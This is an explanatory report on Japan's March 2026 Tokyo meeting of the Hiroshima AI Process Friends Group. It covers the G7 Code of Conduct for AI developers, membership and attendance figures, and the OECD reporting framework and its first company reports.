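# Japan's March 2026 ministerial meeting on AI use

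## The announcement and the Hiroshima AI Process

On 19 February 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced that Japan would hold a ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence in Tokyo the following month. The meeting was for the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose member governments support principles for AI and a code of conduct for the organisations that develop it. The G7 countries agreed both texts in 2023, and neither is legally binding. The meeting took place on 15 and 16 March, by which time the group had 66 members.

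Takaichi made the announcement in a video message to the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the fourth in a series of international conferences on AI that the United Kingdom began in 2023. Her special adviser Yoshimasa Uno attended in person, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The prime minister's office has the same message on a page dated 20 February, a day later than the foreign ministry's.

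In *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, Takaichi (2026) used two sentences to say that Japan would hold a ministerial meeting in Tokyo in March and that she hoped to build on the results of the Delhi summit. She also said that a "leading AI company from India" had joined the companies and organisations that support the Friends Group, and that Japan intended to host an AI Summit, a later conference in the same series as Delhi, "at the earliest opportunity".

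Little in the February message was new, but it gave the planned meeting a larger audience and the prime minister's backing. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which organised the Tokyo meeting, had published the dates four months earlier in its *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). Its slides of 2 December, *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), a briefing on international developments, already listed ministers and senior officials as expected participants. Takaichi had also told government agencies in December to work towards an AI Summit in Japan, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*.

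Takaichi did not name the Indian company, which was almost certainly Infosys, an IT services group. The ministry's partner lists from October and November 2025 do not include Infosys, but *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists it as a partner. CAIDP is a US non-profit and is itself a partner. Infosys also says it is the first Indian organisation to take part in the reporting framework, the questionnaire in which AI developers publicly explain how they apply the code of conduct.

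### Why the press called it a meeting on "AI use"

The phrase "AI use" comes from the headline of a 19 February Jiji Press report, *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*. The body text reads "the utilization of artificial intelligence". Takaichi's message gave the meeting no theme beyond the group's name.

In official papers the main theme is AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and company practices that limit the risks of AI. The December slides set out a plan to discuss governance, with the worldwide spread of an "AI ecosystem" as a further aim. By March the communications ministry had added a second theme, and its *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) uses "AI governance and social deployment" throughout. "Social deployment" is the ministry's translation of *shakai jissō*, literally "implementation in society", and means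 putting AI to practical use in the economy and in public services. A Ministry of Foreign Affairs press release of 16 March described the subject more vaguely, as "AI governance and other matters".

Jiji's word "utilization" describes the second theme fairly but leaves out the first. About half of the programme concerned how to control AI, but a reader who saw only the headline would have expected a conference on how to spread it.

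The second theme had already appeared at earlier international meetings. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Japanese officials wrote in the ministry's slides that the focus of these summits seemed to have moved from "safety" to "opportunity", meaning innovation, research and investment. The G7 leaders' statement on AI, issued in Canada that June, dealt mostly with adoption by public bodies and small and medium-sized businesses, and with AI's demand for energy. The ministry gave much the same reason for pairing the two themes in its Japanese summary of the March 2026 meeting's results, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, noting that the G7, the G20 and the AI summits all stress both governance and deployment.

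### From a proposal in 2016 to the documents of 2023

The G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) both support the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 is an informal group of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, plus the European Union. Its presidency rotates among the countries each year, and the country holding it hosts the meetings and largely sets the agenda. The G7 has no permanent staff, so it often turns to the OECD for long-term work. The OECD is an intergovernmental body in Paris that studies economic policy and writes standards for its members, most of them wealthy. Japan joined in 1964, the first Asian country to do so. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019, four years before the Hiroshima documents.

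In April 2016, Takaichi, then communications minister, proposed an international set of basic rules for AI development at a meeting of G7 information and communication technology ministers that she chaired in Takamatsu. The Japan Times reported at the time that she put forward eight principles, including human control over AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy, and that the other ministers generally supported her call for further discussion.

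Ten years later, in her message to the Tokyo meeting, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, Takaichi (2026) recalled the proposal and said that it had led to a set of "AI R&D Guidelines". She presented Japan's later work, including the Hiroshima AI Process, as a continuation of it. This is a politician's account of her own record, and in 2016 she won only an agreement to keep talking. But the communications ministry's annual white paper does record steps in between. Its chapter on international strategy, *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), traces the G7's discussions of the digital economy back to the Takamatsu meeting and records that in 2019, again with Japan in the chair, the G20 agreed its first principles for "human-centred" AI.

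The Hiroshima AI Process began in May 2023, when generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, was spreading fast. At their summit in Hiroshima, G7 leaders told their ministers to work out a common approach to it. The ministers had interim results by September. On 30 October the leaders issued the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The Code lists 11 voluntary actions, which range from assessing risks before release to labelling AI-generated content. In early December the ministers completed a "Comprehensive Policy Framework", and the leaders endorsed it a few days later.

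That framework has four parts:

- an OECD report on how the G7 countries understand generative AI
- the Guiding Principles, now with a second version for everyone who builds, supplies or uses AI
- the Code of Conduct for developers
- a promise of joint projects, for example research on countering disinformation

Takaichi calls the result "the first international norms for generative AI". The OECD and G20 principles of 2019 already covered AI in general, so the claim to be first depends on the word "generative". The norms are not legally binding, and the G7 created no regulator or penalties to enforce the Code of Conduct. It relied on publicity instead. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 agreed on a reporting framework, which the OECD opened in February 2025.

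### The Friends Group

Rules that only the G7 supports leave out most of the world, so in May 2024 Japan used its turn as chair of the OECD's annual ministerial meeting to launch the Friends Group, with 49 countries and regions. Then prime minister Fumio Kishida announced it at a side event on generative AI, which OpenAI head Sam Altman joined online. In his speech to the ministers, which appears in the Government of Japan's *Co-creation of the Flow of Change* (2024), Kishida appealed to them as "nations united by a common purpose".

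It was less clear what the members would do together. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reported that Kishida said they would work to implement the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. But the Code addresses developers, so a government can do little more than encourage its own companies to follow it. A news report on Nordot (2024) said Kishida pledged to lead the way on "global regulations" through the new group. Nothing since then fits that description. The ministry's slides list the group's activities as exchanging information about national AI policies and industries, sharing knowledge about the Hiroshima AI Process, and talking with companies and academics. Members meet regularly online and about once a year in person.

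Joining appears to require only a declaration of support. The communications ministry's membership page, *Supporters* (2025), defines the group as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". The page sets no entry test and mentions no treaty, fee or required legislation. When countries such as Viet Nam and Cambodia joined in 2024, the ministry added one line for each to its *News & Updates* (2025) page.

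Some governments nevertheless see a benefit. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament in 2025 that membership lets the country participate directly in international discussions and policy-making on AI, according to Twentytwo13's *Cooperation with other nations, international bodies allows Malaysia to be involved*. Membership may be worthwhile for a country outside both the G7 and the OECD, even if the group makes no binding decisions.

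### The Partners' Community

The Partners' Community is a parallel body for companies and other organisations. Japan launched it on 28 February 2025 at the Friends Group's first in-person meeting, which senior officials from about 40 countries and regions attended. It began with 16 members, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce from the United States, seven Japanese companies including NTT and SoftBank, and the OECD and the World Bank.

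The partners are to help member governments understand and apply the Hiroshima AI Process, and to bring more AI developers into the reporting framework. According to the ministry's March 2025 paper, *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向*, partners take on no financial or other obligations and decide for themselves what to do.

These terms attract a varied group. By November 2025 the list had grown to 30 organisations, including Anthropic, the United Nations Development Programme, the French AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. It did not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. A place on the list is therefore weak evidence of how an organisation handles risk. The reports that some partners have published under the reporting framework are much more informative.

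### Who belongs, and who does not

The Friends Group's membership figures differ between official statements because the group kept growing. All the membership totals below count the European Union as one member.

| Date | Friends Group | Partners' Community |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | not yet founded |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| November 2025 | 59 | 30 |
| 19 February 2026 | 60 | no figure given |
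| 16 March 2026 | 66 | 38 |

Ten countries account for most of the rise. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined during 2024. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt had joined by October 2025, and Switzerland by November.

The jump from 60 in Takaichi's February message to 66 in March is harder to explain. Either six governments joined in the last weeks before the meeting, perhaps because of it, or the February text used an outdated count. Peru is a newcomer, since it is not on the October list but sent a minister-level representative to Tokyo as a member. Kazakhstan is another recent addition. Safin's *Japan noted Kazakhstan’s strong potential in the field of AI* reports that Japan's communications minister welcomed its participation, but does not say when it joined.

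The total also slightly overstates the group's reach, because 28 of the 58 entries on the ministry's October 2025 list are the European Union and its 27 member states. The rest include the other G7 countries, India, South Korea, Australia, the United Arab Emirates, eight Southeast Asian countries and five Latin American ones. Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria were the only African members. Europe accounted for more than half of the list. Japanese officials often stress that the group includes the "Global South", a loose term for developing countries, and most of the later members do fit that description.

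The most notable absence from the October list is China, the only country besides the United States with a large group of developers at or near the front of the field. Russia is not on the list either. Brazil sent an observer to the March meeting but has not joined.

In July 2026 these three countries became founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. At a ceremony in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organization, which China had proposed the year before, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more acceded soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Unlike the Friends Group, the organization is based on a formal agreement between states and will have a permanent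 headquarters.

Several Friends Group members also signed in Shanghai, including Serbia and, in Southeast Asia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia. The Friends Group's terms allowed this because members don't promise Japan money or loyalty. India, which has belonged to the Friends Group since its launch, was not among the Shanghai founders, as Starr (2026) pointed out in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*.

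## The Tokyo meeting of 15 and 16 March 2026

The Friends Group met at the Hotel New Otani in Tokyo, where it had held its first in-person meeting a year earlier. The communications ministry hosted the meeting with the OECD and the World Bank. Jiji Press reported the announcement in February, but there is little independent reporting on the meeting itself. Most accounts come from the organisers and participating governments.

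### Sunday: speeches and roundtables

Takaichi did not attend, but Noriko Horiuchi, a state minister (the second political rank in a Japanese ministry), read out a message from her at the opening ceremony. Takaichi said she had made AI "a cornerstone of our national growth strategy" since taking office in October 2025, and she treated safety mainly as a condition for that growth. She wanted governments to share "an interoperable ecosystem that minimizes the risks posed by AI", including risks to information security. In AI policy, interoperability usually means that following one set of rules helps an organisation to meet another, but Takaichi did not say which rules she meant.

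She was more specific about Japan's work abroad, saying that Japan would help to develop AI that reflects other countries' languages and cultures, train specialists, support joint research and work on local problems. She gave no budget or dates for this work.

The communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, then called for "collaboration, implementation, and action", according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Southeast Asian ministers gave both ministerial keynotes. Chea Vandeth, Cambodia's minister of post and telecommunications, described his country's experience of adopting and governing AI and asked for cooperation on shared problems. His guiding principles were transparency, fairness and putting people first, according to his ministry's *Minister Chea Vandeth Leads the Ministry Delegation to the 2nd Meeting* (2026). The same page describes in more detail his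 separate talk with Hayashi, in which the two reviewed progress under a joint memorandum signed in January and discussed cybersecurity, digital infrastructure and training.

The other keynote speaker was Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister. The nearest thing to a record of his views is a notice in the Embassy of Malaysia in Tokyo's *News From Mission* about his own meeting with Hayashi that day. Its themes included a "data gap", "agile governance" and a "leapfrog" advantage. Japanese officials often use "agile governance" to mean rules that governments revise frequently as technology changes. "Leapfrogging" usually means that a country which adopts a technology late can skip the older stages. Both ideas suit a government that wants to use AI soon, without waiting for a complete set of laws.

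After the keynotes, Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, gave the expert talk. The ministry's Takuo Imagawa and the two co-hosts then gave presentations, in which the OECD announced a pilot of a revised reporting framework and the World Bank announced an AI Academy.

At the roundtables, officials, companies and academics discussed the meeting's two themes, AI governance and social deployment. The moderators included Yuko Harayama, who heads the Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international network of experts. As late as 16 February, slides by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications described a discussion of AI governance alone.

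Eight organisations exhibited at the hotel, including Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, the Japanese electronics company NEC and Fayston Preparatory School. The day ended with a reception, where Hayashi spoke again, as did Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy.

### Monday: four rooms and a closing ceremony

Monday began with more presentations, including one by Marte Ingul, a state secretary in Norway's digitalisation ministry. In *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, Ingul (2026) thanked the hosts and praised Japan's "leadership and foresight" in bringing countries together.

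The participants then split into four rooms for about three hours to discuss governance and deployment. The moderators were:

- Audrey Plonk, deputy director of the OECD's science, technology and innovation directorate
- Arisa Ema, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo
- Christine Zhenwei Qiang, a global director in the World Bank's digital department
- Denise Wong, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency that handles AI governance there

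These sessions took up more of the second day than any other item on the published programme, but their public record is the least detailed. The ministry's account lists the topics and moderators but no arguments or disagreements. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications adds only that participants in the roundtable and breakout sessions shared experiences, good practice, problems and possible solutions.

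At the closing ceremony, Jun Mukoyama, a parliamentary vice-minister at the communications ministry, announced the Action Plan 2026, a list of voluntary projects for the coming year. Tomoaki Shimada, parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, gave the final speech. He repeated much of Takaichi's message, including AI's place in the growth strategy and the promise of AI ecosystems suited to each country, and explicitly named the Global South. *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA’s attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarizes the speech.

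Visits and meetings also took place outside the official programme. Gobind stayed on to visit NEC and Toshiba on 17 March, and the Norwegian embassy held a roundtable on industrial AI for companies. The foreign ministry took a group of visiting officials to see AI start-ups.

### Who came

The ministry counted 190 participants from 34 of the 66 Friends Group members, including Japan, and from one observer country, Brazil. A much higher share of the partners attended, 32 of 38. Attending was easy for many of them because they are Japanese companies or, like Oracle and Box, belong to the community through their Japanese subsidiaries.

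Brazil attended because Japan's foreign ministry had invited AI policy officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries to Japan from 14 to 20 March, and the Friends Group meeting was the first stop on their tour (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). The officials' attendance is weaker evidence of interest in the Hiroshima AI Process than a delegation sent on a government's own initiative would be. Three of the six Southeast Asian countries, Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia, also sent ministerial-level representatives. The others were the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam.

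The February slides put the group at 62 members three days before Takaichi gave the figure as 60, so her number was already out of date. The newest members were the Philippines, Senegal and Peru. Four more governments must have joined in the month before the meeting.

### What "ministerial-level" covers

The meeting was announced in February as a ministerial one. The communications ministry reported "ministerial-level" participation from nine countries, about a quarter of the members present: Japan, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Indonesia, Peru, Finland and Switzerland. Japan was the only G7 country among them, and Indonesia was the only other G20 member.

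Norway's entry shows that the label includes people who are not ministers. A Norwegian state secretary is a political appointee who works under a minister and has no seat in the cabinet. In *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, Ingul (2026) recalled leading the delegation to Tokyo, so Norway evidently sent nobody more senior. Japan's Digital Agency described her as "acting state secretary" to the minister, and a parliamentary vice-minister, the third political rank in Japan, represented the agency at a meeting with her.

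The meeting consisted mostly of officials and companies. Full ministers from Japan, Malaysia and Cambodia attended. The ministry's account does not name the representatives of Laos, Indonesia, Peru, Finland or Switzerland, so the total number of ministers was between three and eight.

### The first meeting, in February 2025

The earlier meeting, on 27 and 28 February 2025, was more modest. A special negotiator from the communications ministry chaired it, and the governments sent senior officials, typically at the level of director-general, who heads a large division in a ministry. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, sent a video message. Matsuo gave the keynote that year too. The delegates visited NEC and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research body, and on the second day presented their national AI policies to each other, according to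 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*.

The meeting's main outcome was the Partners' Community. Thirteen of its 16 founding organisations spoke, and Harayama then gave the closing speech. She said that people must keep their autonomy as AI systems become more autonomous. She also said that voluntary participation, without legal obligations, was what distinguished the Friends Group from the many other international frameworks, according to NICT's *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025). The participants did not adopt an action plan.

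| | February 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Friends Group | 55 | 66 |
| Members attending | about 40 | 34 |
| Share of members attending | about 73% | 52% |
| Level of government delegates | senior officials | ministerial level from nine countries |
| Organisations in the Partners' Community | 16 | 38 |
| Main product | Partners' Community | Action Plan 2026 |

Rank, membership and company participation all rose between the two meetings, but fewer governments attended the second. If members had attended at the 2025 rate, about 48 would have come.

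Attendance fell more steeply among the older members. At least five of the 34 members that attended in 2026 had joined after the first meeting: Malaysia, Indonesia, Switzerland, Peru and the Philippines. At most 29 of the 55 earlier members therefore attended, compared with about 40 the year before. More than a quarter of the older members that came in 2025 did not return in 2026.

### A turn to the Global South, or fading interest elsewhere

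One possible explanation for the figures is that Japan is steering the group towards developing countries, above all in Southeast Asia. Both keynote speakers and four of the nine ministerial-level delegations came from Southeast Asia. The World Bank, which had only given a presentation in 2025, co-hosted the 2026 meeting. Two months before the meeting, Hayashi had travelled to Viet Nam, where he and the digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a joint statement on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting with Japan* (2026).

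This was only a small change of direction, though, because Japan was pursuing an existing policy harder. In its slides on the first meeting, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had already listed closer ties beyond the G7 and training for developing countries among the aims.

The other explanation is that wealthy and powerful members have lost interest. No G7 government except Japan sent anyone of ministerial level, and neither did India or South Korea. The ministry reported that the G7 countries took part in 2025, but in its account of the 2026 meeting it did not say whether they did or list the 34 members present. It is therefore unclear whether the US government, for example, sent anyone, although American companies did attend.

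The absence of G7 ministers does not count as a decline, because the first meeting was for senior officials and G7 ministers were not expected at that one either. They also have their own forum, and had met in Montréal in December 2025. The timing of other AI summits is a less convincing explanation for the lower turnout. The 2026 meeting came a month after the Delhi summit, but the 2025 meeting was even closer to a summit, in the same month as the one in Paris.

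Japan's turn to Southeast Asia and the lower turnout among older members are therefore both well documented. It is not known whether the largest powers account for the lower turnout. European Union members make up much of the older group, so most of the missing delegations may well have been from smaller European states.

### How the Action Plan came about

The communications ministry wrote that the Action Plan "was formulated" on the basis of the two days of talks. In the plan, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) presented its projects as "following the discussions at the Meeting".

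A one-page Japanese summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications suggests that the project groups and their leaders were settled before the closing ceremony. The summary describes the plan as due to be announced at the ceremony, so officials wrote it beforehand. It lists the same five groups of projects as the final text, with the same governments, companies and organisations leading each group. The final text splits some of the groups into separate activities.

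Officials probably began compiling the summary before Monday's breakout sessions, though it has no date to confirm this. The plan's annex contains paragraphs from about 20 organisations describing what each will do or already does, and large companies rarely approve such text in an afternoon. Singapore's entry begins "IMDA is happy to co-lead with MIC", using the initials of its agency and of Japan's communications ministry, and reads like a reply to a request sent in advance.

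The text was settled early, as is normal in diplomacy, where delegates need their governments' approval before they commit to anything. The breakout sessions therefore probably had little influence on the plan. They may have helped people understand each other's projects or find partners, but there is no sign that they changed which projects went ahead.

### Does repeated dialogue build cooperation?

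Ayako Takemi, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo who has advised the Japanese government on science diplomacy, thinks such meetings take effect more slowly. In *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, the abstract of a conference talk, she notes that governments only partly understand generative AI and have chosen different ways to control it. Some passed binding laws, while others relied on voluntary promises or state supervision. She argues that summit declarations rarely lead to lasting cooperation under these conditions, so it makes sense to agree on the evidence first.

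Takemi bases her case on the whole Hiroshima AI Process, from the OECD's first study to the principles, which the G7 intended to update. Companies then reported on their practices, the OECD analysed the reports, and feedback went into a new version of the questionnaire. Takemi also cites the March meeting, which had 190 participants and three-hour sessions, as "deliberation at scale". She sees the tour for officials from Brazil and Southeast Asia as a sign that participation is widening. She concludes that the participants gained "a shared vocabulary and comparable practices".

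The March meeting is weak evidence for this. If all 190 people joined the breakout sessions, each room held nearly 50, and an equal split would have given each person less than four minutes to speak. That is enough time to state a position but hardly enough to work through a disagreement. Attendance and duration also measure only the effort put into a meeting. Sustained dialogue also requires the same parties to return, and many of the governments present in 2025 did not.

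Norway is a better example for Takemi. In May 2026, Ingul spoke at a conference in Oslo for Japanese and Norwegian companies. She said it continued the Tokyo conversation at Japan's initiative. She also recalled a Japanese colleague explaining *ma*, a word for the meaningful pause between things, to her on the sidelines of the March meeting. Takemi values this kind of personal contact, although what followed was a bilateral business event rather than joint work on AI rules.

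Cambodia's memorandum with Japan and the ASEAN statement both date from January, before the meeting, so ministers may have come to Tokyo because of existing ties rather than formed those ties there.

Opinions also differ on how much this kind of cooperation can achieve. Harayama had praised the absence of legal obligations as the Friends Group's distinctive quality. CAIDP, itself a partner, welcomed the Hiroshima AI Process in June 2025 but told the G7 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights" and asked for enforceable laws. A shared vocabulary could make such laws easier to write, but the group's members are not required to write them.

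Takemi's best evidence is the reporting framework, where the exchange had a visible result. After organisations commented on the questionnaire, the OECD simplified it, partly to make it easier for smaller companies to take part.

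## The code of conduct and the first company reports

The revised questionnaire that the OECD announced in Tokyo grew out of a first round of reports on the Code of Conduct. The G7 wrote the Code for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". These include foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many products. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* does not set a level of computing power or ability above which a system counts as advanced. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may all endorse it.

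The Code has 11 actions. In plain words, developers should:

1. find, assess and reduce risks before and after release, using their own tests and independent outside ones
2. look for weaknesses after release and, "where appropriate", for incidents and patterns of misuse
3. publish what each system can and cannot do, and what people should not use it for
4. work towards sharing information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers
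5. adopt and publish policies for managing risk, including privacy policies
6. protect their systems against hackers, thieves and disloyal staff
7. help people to recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible
8. put research and money into reducing risks
9. give priority to AI that helps with the world's greatest problems, such as climate change, health and education
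10. help to write international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them
11. manage the quality of their data, and protect personal data and intellectual property

Under Action 1, the G7 lists these dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. Developers are to pay attention to them "as appropriate", so they decide which ones to test for.

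### What the Code leaves to the developer

Action 4, on incidents, gives developers even more discretion. The G7 asks them to "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents, but it does not define an incident, specify which authority should receive reports or set a deadline. Developers should share evaluation reports and details of dangerous capabilities "as appropriate", and the same qualifier applies to what they should tell public authorities. They should also respect intellectual property in all of this.

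A company that told one trade association about one serious failure, six months late, could reasonably claim that it had followed action 4. So could a company that had ten failures and judged none of them appropriate to share.

Other passages are firmer. Under action 6, developers should keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access and run a programme to detect insider threats. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The introduction states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to human rights. This is close to a ban, but the developer again judges which risks are substantial.

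The loose wording fits the purpose the G7 gave the Code. The G7 called the list of actions a "living document" and asked organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It also accepted that countries would put the actions into practice in different ways.

The G7's companion text for everyone else, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, is looser still. It repeats the headings of the 11 actions as principles, without the explanations, and applies them "when and as relevant and appropriate". The G7 acknowledges that only developers can carry out some of them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, for example, cannot protect the model's weights. The text also adds a twelfth principle, not found in the Code, that all AI actors should improve their own digital literacy and, where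 appropriate, other people's. The hospital could apply this by teaching its staff when to distrust the tool.

### From the Code to 39 questions

The G7 had promised in the Code to introduce ways of monitoring it. In 2024 its digital working group asked the OECD to design one, and 17 organisations helped with the draft. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, list Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and SaferAI among them. (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process.)

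Twenty organisations from 10 countries tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They ranged from global technology companies to start-ups and firms that audit AI. After the pilot, the G7 planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, remove anything those schemes already covered, build an online form and create a brand for organisations that took part.

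The final reporting form dropped at least one useful part of the pilot, a reference to a list of specific risks. In the pilot version, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), the OECD asked how an organisation identifies "the risks referenced in Action 1" and pointed to the list. In the final version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, it asks more generally how an organisation defines and classifies risks "related to AI". The questions no longer mention biological weapons or self-copying models, so a developer can answer all of them without saying whether its models could help somebody make a biological weapon.

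The final questionnaire has seven parts and 39 questions.

| Part | Actions covered | Questions | What organisations describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | how they define risks, test systems and use outside experts |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | how they fix weaknesses, guard model weights and protect privacy and copyright |
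| 3. Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | what they publish about their systems and training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | how they train staff, and how they record and share incidents |
| 5. Content authentication | 7, 10 | 2 | how users can recognise AI and its output |
| 6. Research on safety and social risks | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | what research they carry out, fund or join |
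| 7. Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | how their work benefits society, including through education |

Only one question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, is a yes-or-no question. The rest have text boxes with no length limit. Several contain multiple smaller questions. The one on information security, for example, covers cybersecurity risks, trade secrets, the handling of vulnerabilities, the frequency of security reviews and insider threats.

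### Filing, checking and delisting

An organisation may file a report if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI member country, or another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations could not take part under these conditions. The study is a joint project of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit.

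The 13 include Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia, all of which sent ministerial-level representatives to Tokyo two months after the study came out. The count may be slightly too high, because organisations in Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus may qualify through the European Union.

To file a report, an organisation answers the questions online and ticks a box to confirm that its information is accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then checks that the organisation is based in an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links. The *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that the OECD "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

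The OECD publishes each report in full under the reporting organisation's name. The OECD may also ask for supporting material, which it does not publish, or for an extra submission during the year. Each organisation has to complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months.

The test of completeness is easy to pass in practice. Bogen and colleagues point out that TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections of its report "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. The OECD still published the company's report.

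Organisations that commit to the Code and file a report may appear under the "HAIP Brand", a display of names and logos on the OECD's website. The OECD stresses that a place there is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It may remove an organisation that:

- turns out not to be based in an eligible place
- has not filed for more than a year
- does not respond in time to a request for an extra submission
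- has acted out of line with its report, or gave information that it did not believe to be accurate

Only the last ground concerns how a company behaves. The OECD does not check the substance of reports, so it would probably have to learn about such a case from someone else, such as a journalist, a court or a former employee.

There is no sign that the OECD has ever delisted an organisation. On 30 November 2026 its online register still showed all 25 reports from the first round. Nine of them, all more than a year old, came from organisations that had published no report since, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks. Under the OECD's rules, these organisations could lose their listing. But the register is also an archive that keeps old reports even from companies that have filed again, so the nine entries don't prove that the OECD has decided to ignore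 its deadline.

### How many reports there were

Official and unofficial counts of the first-round reports range from 17 to 25. Most of the differences arise because the counts were made on different dates, and can be explained using the publication dates in the register.

| Date | Total reports | New since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 | the first group, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
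| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys |

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports. CAIDP gives 17 for April 2025. Its list lacks MGOIT, a Romanian firm, and West Lake, an American research and education service, each with fewer than ten employees. The OECD analysed 20 reports that September, and the Brookings study covers 24 because its count ended in late November. CAIDP counted 25 on 4 May 2026, so the total had not changed for four months and no company had published a second report by the time of the Tokyo meeting.

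The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives a wrong figure. It states that the first round produced 25 reports and that the OECD analysed them in its 2025 paper, but five of the 25 did not exist when the paper came out.

Nine of the first 24 reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. The G7 set up the scheme, but no organisation in three of its seven member countries, Britain, France and Italy, took part.

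Bogen and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire completed it. Meta and Mistral AI were among those that did not, and neither appears in the register as of 30 November 2026.

### What the OECD found

In the OECD working paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* (25 September 2025), Perset and Fialho Esposito summarise by subject what the organisations wrote about their practices in the 20 reports. They present the results as preliminary and did not test whether the organisations follow the practices they reported.

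The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* lists ten summary findings. Many organisations combine measurements with expert judgement and use red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches them. Larger firms pay more attention to risks to society as a whole and have more advanced ways of evaluating them.

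Companies that sell to consumers tend to publish "system cards", documents about a model's abilities, limits and test results. Those that sell to other businesses put much of the same information into contracts, which the public can't read. Many companies are in contact with academics and governments, but their contact with civil society is less developed.

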